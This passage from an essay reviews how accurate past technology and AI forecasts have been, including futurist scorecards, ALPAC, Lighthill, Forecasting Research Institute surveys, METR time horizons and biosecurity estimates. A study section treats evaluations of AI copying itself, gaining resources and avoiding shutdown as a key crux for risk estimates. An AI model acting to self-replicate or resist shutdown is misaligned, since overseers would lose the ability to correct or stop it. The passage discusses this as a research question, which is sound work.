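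In Mullins's main statistical analysis, 152 of 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded. In another 84 cases the predicted event happened, but too early or too late for the forecast to count as a success. Counting those cases, 236 of the predicted events (56%) had happened at some point. An official deciding whether to prepare for a technology may care most about whether it will ever work, while one deciding when to replace a weapon needs the date.

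Kott and Perconti used a much more generous rule. A technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They argued that whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics as well as technology. Their assessors could also give partial credit and typically gave half a point to the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors.

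The success rate of the same 81 forecasts depended on how Kott and Perconti measured it. The average score was 76%, but 81% of the forecasts were at least half right, and 89% had at least pointed to a promising area of research. That last standard is easy to meet, because scientists can work on a machine for decades without making it useful.

Kott and Perconti also removed caveats before scoring. When a source said a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they rewrote the forecast to say it would be available by then. This made scoring possible, but it could count cautious writers as wrong for forecasts they had not really made.

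Accuracy also varied by subject. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because they were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference, with an average score of 87% for technologies that gather, process or attack information and 65% for vehicles, weapons and protection. In Mullins's study, 18% of economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of technology forecasts.

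Even studies with a similar rule and subject can disagree. Fye and colleagues' study came from an earlier project at Mullins's firm, and Mullins kept its timing rule. For technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues found a 14% success rate when the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead, while Mullins found a rate more than twice as high for those looking at least ten years ahead. Fye and colleagues left out forecasts of more than 20 years, but the choice of documents probably mattered too. In Mullins's study, success rates for individual documents with at least ten scored forecasts ranged from 18% to 68%.

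A success rate is also hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can score 100% by predicting that nobody will build a time machine, and Karnofsky says Heinlein got some of his successes in roughly this way. Mullins estimated that someone who guessed dates at random would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method did better than that, but expert opinion succeeded just 17% of the time. The statistical test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but the lack of such a result is not evidence that the method was better.

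Expert forecasts did worse than forecasts based on measured trends, 49% of which succeeded. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the weakness may lie in that report and not in expert judgement. Some of the report's wording was also puzzling. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

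### Reading the same record strictly or generously

Karnofsky concludes that the three science fiction writers did reasonably well overall. He was answering people who doubt forecasts about AI because they think past futurists failed, so he had an argument to defend. He is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books.

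Arb scored 11 of Asimov's forecasts about technological capabilities as correct and 4 as incorrect, a success rate of 73%. This rate excludes another 8 forecasts that Arb judged ambiguous or near misses. A stricter reader could count these as failures, which would lower the rate to 48%.

Leaving out ambiguous forecasts avoids penalizing a writer for vague wording. The argument for counting them as misses is that an official who has spent money on what the forecast described would still consider a near miss a miss, and that a forecaster who is often vague should not score better than one who makes claims others can check.

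The record of the inventor Ray Kurzweil raises the same problem. Volunteers scored the many predictions he made in 1999 on a scale from true to false, with "weakly true" and "weakly false" in between. Of his predictions for 2009, about as many were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the others by almost three to one, and 52% of the predictions were rated false. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record "something between 'mediocre' and 'fine'". Counting only the predictions rated true would make the record look worse.

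Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that their 100 innovations were very likely. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) says the most natural reading is that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, so they were hugely overconfident. He finds support for this in a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. They must therefore have thought that each of the main 100 had a better than 83% chance.

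Karnofsky sees the same result more favourably, because a forecaster who is right 45% of the time about interesting questions can be useful even if they claimed to be nearly certain. That is fair if the reader corrects for the overconfidence, since anyone who believed Kahn and Wiener would have been wrong about more than half of their list.

### From published forecasts to dismissed ones

These studies scored forecasts in general, whether or not experts had dismissed them, so a 45% success rate does not mean that a dismissed forecast has a 45% chance of coming true. If experts were one-third as likely to dismiss a forecast that comes true as one that fails, their dismissal would reduce a 45% chance to about 21%. The true ratio could be higher or lower, and the studies provide only a few clues about it.

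Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Kott and Perconti do not say how many of the five errors were rejected developments that happened, so between none and five of the nine rejected developments came true, or 0% to 56%. The study is too small to settle much, but it suits the question because it includes the rejections that turned out to be correct.

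At least five of the 81 military forecasts are predictions that something will not happen, all from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He wrote that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Ralph Peters put both on aircraft in a novel. Kott and Perconti do not publish the score for each forecast, so readers can't tell from the study who was right.

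Kahn and Wiener also named ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would happen by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's panel scored the 100 innovations they expected but not the ten they rejected. Scoring those ten would have taken little extra work and would have tested their dismissals as well as their predictions.

Arb's study is larger, but its evidence is less direct. Its scorers rated, on a five-point scale, how far each forecast went beyond what people already thought at the time. The top two ratings went to forecasts that were oddly detailed, went beyond the current trend or had no trend to support them. Experts were presumably more likely to dismiss these.

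| Writer | All scored forecasts | Difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 correct (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

Overall, the difficult forecasts came true almost as often as the rest. This fits the view that conventional opinion was a poor guide to what would happen. But the scorers judged difficulty decades later, when they already knew the outcome. A forecast that came true in surprising detail may look more difficult than an equally difficult one that failed. A forecast could also be difficult without being dismissed, since experts may never have heard of a remark in one of Clarke's essays.

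Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time on difficult questions, while Heinlein was almost always wrong. Who made a forecast is therefore much more informative than whether it goes against conventional opinion, though an official in 1964 would have needed a record of their earlier forecasts to know that Asimov was more reliable than Heinlein.

For warnings about hazards, the closest to a count is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in a European Environment Agency report. They reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four clearly were. The others included real hazards, unsettled scientific questions, and alarms that had never led to regulation.

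This suggests that critics are too quick to call a warning a false alarm. It does not show that the other 84 warnings were correct, because some were still unresolved. The sample also includes only warnings prominent enough for critics to cite as overreactions, so it would leave out any that officials rejected and everyone then forgot. The critics were often judging past decisions to regulate, whereas experts who dismiss a technology forecast are predicting what people will be able to build.

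A proper count would start with the rejections. Researchers could take all the proposals that a military inventions board received over 20 years and have one group decide, without knowing the outcomes, which replies rejected a specific claim. A different group would then find out which of those claims came true. If 5% of 400 rejected claims came true, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The researchers would also need to follow the accepted proposals to tell whether the board's rejections were any better than chance.

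Counting how often dismissed forecasts come true would take a lot of reading. Arb needed about eight weeks and a team of contractors to score three writers. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes promising early work on automating parts of Arb's method so that it can score many more people. If that succeeds, the same tools might be able to search old reviews and committee papers for dismissals.

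Even a perfect count would leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their own study, because a country can suffer a catastrophic surprise from a weapon it never thought about. But failing to foresee a technology is a different problem from dismissing a forecast, because it calls for a wider search for possibilities rather than a second look at one already identified.

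### A stronger form of the argument

The argument from past mistakes becomes much more convincing with a more modest conclusion:

1. Experts have sometimes dismissed true forecasts, so a dismissal lowers the chance that a forecast is true but does not reduce it to zero.
2. Some mistaken dismissals had flaws that people could have found at the time.
3. A small chance of a large loss can justify some action.
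4. So officials should examine the reasons for a dismissal, and take precautions whose cost is small compared with the loss they would prevent.

This version does not require experts to be bad judges, and it works even if only 8% of dismissed forecasts come true. The examination may still show that the experts were right.

How useful it is to check the experts' reasons depends on how well the check separates true forecasts from false ones. Take the 780 dismissed forecasts in the earlier example, of which 60 were true. Suppose reviewers flag a serious gap in the experts' reasoning for 80% of the true forecasts and 20% of the false ones. They would flag 192 forecasts, 48 of them true, so a flagged forecast would have a 25% chance of being true. The chance for the others would fall to 2%.

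Reviewers could check whether an objection rules out only one way of doing something, since Rutherford made that mistake about atomic energy. They could also ask whether the expert is rejecting the technology or only the date, since Mullins's results show that many events happen outside the predicted period. If the objection is about cost, they could check whether the cost has been falling steadily. Computer forecasts have done well, which suggests that a long, steady trend is worth taking seriously, although some trends stop.

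The experts should also give the probability they assign to the forecast. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. An official who ignored that phrase might have acted on the number.

How much a dismissal should change an official's plans depends on the cost of acting. The break-even rule justifies spending up to $200 million on a measure that would prevent a 20% chance of losing $1 billion. If a dismissal lowers the chance to 8%, the limit falls to about $80 million, so the official should drop a $150 million programme but keep a $10 million one.

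One objection is that this reasoning lets people justify almost any precaution by claiming an enormous loss. If the real loss is $100 million instead of $1 billion, the limit falls from $77 million to $7.7 million, and even the smaller programme is no longer worth its cost. Reviewers therefore have to examine the loss estimate as carefully as the experts' reasons for rejecting the forecast.

Officials also hear more warnings than they can afford to act on. Acting on all 780 dismissed forecasts, at $10 million each, would cost $7.8 billion. Acting only on the 192 the reviewers picked out would cost $1.9 billion, plus the cost of the reviews, and would still cover 48 of the 60 that came true.

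## Forecasts of AI progress: which were too low and which too high

Most recent AI forecasts on record are probabilities and dates, which are harder to mark right or wrong than a flat rejection like Lord Cherwell's view of the German rocket. A claim that an event is impossible is wrong if the event happens, but one surprise does not prove a low estimate wrong, as with Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction. A run of surprises suggests that the estimates were too low. In recent years, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, but AI researchers and companies have also promised machines that arrived decades late or have not arrived yet.

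### Two official reports

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machine translation might be a reality in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

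Ten years later, the US agencies funding this research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. In 1966, ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, which took slightly longer than ordinary translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

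ALPAC was right that machine translation had missed Dostert's dates, and largely right about the following decade. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran in 1970 to skim Russian scientific papers, and in 1977 Canada began translating its weather bulletins by computer. Both were useful, but only where readers could tolerate errors or the texts used a small vocabulary. Google Translate came out in 2006 and offered free translation of almost any text. It learned from huge collections of documents that people had translated, whereas the programs ALPAC examined followed rules that linguists had written.

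The committee wrote about what anyone could predict in 1966 and never claimed that machine translation was impossible. It recommended that the government keep funding research on language and computers, but US support for machine translation almost disappeared for more than a decade. It is hard to say how much this slowed progress, because learning from examples requires fast computers and large stores of digital text, which researchers in the 1970s lacked.

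The mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict on AI as a whole in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, published in 1973. He approved of automating specific tasks and of using computers to study the brain, but he thought that attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots had failed. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", meaning that the number of possibilities multiplies as a program looks further ahead. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that looks *n* moves ahead has to consider:

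positions = 35^*n*

Looking two moves ahead in chess produces about 1,225 positions, and looking six ahead produces about 1.8 billion. This was a serious obstacle for a 1973 program that examined every line of play. But a program can skip lines already shown to be worse than another, and in the best case this cuts the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. Computers also became much faster. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that researchers had always known about this combinatorial explosion and were working on ways around it.

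Lighthill also described letters from scientists who thought that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. He was right to doubt both dates, and he advised readers to remember how earlier predictions had turned out. His own prediction that AI would split into separate fields was less accurate, since a single model can now translate, write software and solve maths problems.

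A judgement can therefore be right about its decade and wrong about what is possible, and which part matters depends on the decision. ALPAC gave good advice for an official deciding in 1966 whether to buy a translation machine, because that decision depended on the next few years. The decision whether to keep a few research groups going depended instead on whether the objections applied to every possible method, and they did not. Britain nevertheless cut most of its AI funding after Lighthill's report and did not restore it on a large scale until 1983.

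### Scores that rose faster than forecasters expected

In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions were about AI's progress on tests over the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what later happened.

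| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters could have been unlucky on the Olympiad result, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for all four results together. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, since one mistake about the general speed of AI progress would make all four outcomes look unlikely. The table is therefore better evidence of one large error than of four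 separate ones.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. So a general suspicion of new technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

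By July 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On these, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Officials can still extend the trend in an AI test score before consulting an expert, and then ask the expert why the score would depart from that trend.

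The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was more than twice the 2026 forecast and matched the 2030 forecast about five years early.

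The size of the miss depends on very few problems, though. The section had only 15, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, so each one changes the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, while no earlier model had solved more than one, although together the earlier models had solved three.

The panel's next test was METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. This is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and a quarter as long if the curve's steepness is 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

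| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | When the 80% horizon will reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and fell 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. The question asks about the longest horizon achieved in 2026, so a weaker model later in the year cannot lower the answer. The experts' median will be too low if any model achieves a horizon more than 18 minutes longer by 31 December, although the error margins on METR's estimates are much wider than 18 minutes.

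The forecasts for an eight-hour horizon also look too late. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, and adding Mythos alone accounted for one doubling. Many panellists probably answered before seeing that result, so they may have changed their dates since.

Their broader expectations have changed less. Panellists rated how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of everyone who answered both times, 74% stayed within a point of their earlier answer. They may be stubborn, or they may reasonably think society will take a long time to adopt AI however quickly its scores rise.

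The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a midpoint of 2050 if that happens. To meet the definition, the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The forecast is about what panellists will agree on, which is slightly different from what will be true. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after the blogger titotal explained an error in how it had interpreted a similarly worded question.

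### Forecasts that were too high

AI researchers and company executives have made the opposite mistake, often in public and with a date attached.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1985 | No machine came close |
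| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals use AI to read scans but employ more radiologists |
| Ford, 2016: a ride-hailing service with fully self-driving cars | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed the company developing them in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

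Simon, who made these forecasts, was a leading AI researcher and later won a Nobel prize in economics. His chess forecast came true, but 30 years later than he predicted. His forecast about work failed more completely, because it covered every job, including manual ones. An official who had planned for mass unemployment by 1985 would have wasted a great deal of money. Lighthill had forecasts like these in mind when he advised checking old predictions.

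Hinton, who warned Congress about AI in 2026, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then, the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Software that makes scans quicker to read can also lead doctors to order more of them. Following Hinton's advice would have left hospitals short of staff even if he had been right about image analysis.

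Self-driving cars were late partly because a good demonstration requires much less reliability than a service. Suppose a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete about 90% of 100-mile demonstration drives without help (0.999^100), and a spectator could easily think the work was nearly finished. But a fleet that drives a million miles a day will need help about 1,000 times a day. Anyone who concluded from the missed dates that the technology would never work was also wrong, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

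The errors in more recent forecasts are measured in months instead of decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has AI systems overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the milestone would take about 35 months from publication instead of 23, and would arrive around March 2028. The team had called 2027 the most likely year, but its median estimate was later.

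These misses do not contradict the panel's misses in the other direction, because progress can be slower than *AI 2027* predicted and still much faster than the median expert expected. An official who hears that "AI forecasts have been too optimistic" or "too pessimistic" needs to ask who made those forecasts and what they covered.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median forecast in 2020 was that the first general AI system was decades away. By the end of 2024 the median had moved up to about 2031, and a year later it was about 2033. These shifts show that forecasters changed their minds in both directions. They don't show that the 2031 forecast failed, because the event has not happened and 2031 has not passed. Metaculus also defines general AI differently from the panel, requiring it to assemble a model car, so the gap between 2033 and 2050 is not a simple measure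 of disagreement.

As with dismissals, people remember the most striking mistakes, so the table cannot show how often AI researchers promise too much.

### Virologists and the laboratory

In biology, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts, along with 22 superforecasters and other top generalists, about the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 matched one in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

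Before learning of o3's result, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. An expert who meant this should have multiplied their estimate by five on learning the result. The institute planned to survey the same people again to find out whether they had, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. Without their answers, the 1.5% is only a prediction of how they would react.

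A later survey gives some reason to doubt that experts' estimates rose that much. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, when the o3 result was already public. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the mix of respondents was different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But a median of 0.3% would be surprising if experts in general had moved to 1.5%.

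These 77 people had also forecast what share of beginners would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and the three groups' forecasts were off by different amounts.

| Group | Forecast with the internet only | Forecast with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

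The virologists did worst, though the ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Their forecast for beginners without AI was already more than four times too high, so overestimating beginners, rather than AI, accounted for much of their error.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is one of the few direct records of experts changing their risk estimates after an AI evaluation result. The modest change makes sense because the trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models, while a dangerous outbreak could also come from a trained scientist or a laboratory accident.

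The forecasters said they would raise their estimates if a future trial found a large benefit from AI. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. In the earlier study, experts thought that governments and companies could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate would be 1.25%. It would fall to 0.4% if companies kept their models' inner workings private and protected them against misuse, and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. A result that raises the estimated risk can therefore also strengthen the case for a rule such as mandatory screening.

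### Naming the evidence in advance

Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In a follow-up the next spring, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out what would change those views. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks.

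At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

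The participants also proposed events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how likely each was and how it would change their view of the risk. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
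| The typical superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to AI alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

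METR's test was the one expected to do most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart a sceptic and a worried participant would be if the testers found these abilities and if they did not, then averaged the two gaps, weighted by how likely each result was. For the median pair of participants, learning the result would shrink the gap by 5.35% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

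The expected change is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent person's estimate today is the average of the estimates they might hold later:

estimate now = (chance of event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it doesn't × estimate if it doesn't)

A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1%, and who would raise it to 1% after some event, can give that event at most a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone who is nearly certain must therefore expect to stay so, but an unlikely event could still change their forecast a lot. If METR did report that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried, though still far less worried than the other group. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not by itself settle this question, which requires testers to conclude that models have all three abilities.

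The sceptics in the study doubted AI's danger more than its capability. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%. But they doubted that such an AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. A breakthrough in mathematics or coding would therefore hardly change their views, while a finding that AI resists shutdown would. This suggests that evaluation results can change the minds of people like these only when the results concern dangerous behaviour.

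For both groups, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people they already trusted. The sceptics would respond if superforecasters changed their minds, but not at all if AI safety researchers did. An official may also take more notice when a respected colleague becomes worried than when a stranger publishes an evaluation score. That can be sensible, because a colleague who changes their mind has presumably seen something new, but it can also keep a whole group wrong.

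The study is a limited guide to officials. Its 22 participants were recruited because they disagreed strongly, and the worried group came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by members of the effective altruism movement. Participants spent ten minutes or less on many questions and did not estimate the effect of several events happening together. They may also have interpreted the same event differently. A sceptic may take an AI "avoiding shutdown" to mean a technicality in a test, while a worried person may think of an AI that defeats a government.

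Some of the sceptics thought even their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### From test scores to the economy

Experts who were wrong about AI's test scores may still be right about its effects on growth and jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI progress and its economic effects. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Under "moderate" progress, AI could do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group expected US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-term forecast of 2.0%.

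Under "rapid" progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists expected growth of 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That would be a large change, but America has seen similar growth and participation rates before. The respondents cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

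A surprise on a benchmark should therefore change an economic forecast only partly. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.3% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 15% chance. Her overall forecast is 2.48%. If a run of surprising test results persuades her that the chance is 40%, her forecast rises by only 0.3 percentage points, to 2.78%.

Her figure of 3.5% could be far too low, and no AI test would show that. Nobody has yet seen an economy with AI of that kind, and forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities might also be underestimating its effects. But with the radiologists and the laboratory trial, people expected too much from AI outside the test. More useful evidence would come from companies that adopt AI heavily, such as whether they produce more or hire fewer beginners.

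Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions has not predicted their views on catastrophe either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' scores on the 38 settled questions in its 2022 tournament had correlations with their estimates of long-term risks that were all close to zero. Few of those questions concerned AI, and more will be settled in 2030. For now, officials cannot decide whose estimate of the danger to trust by checking who predicted the gold medal.
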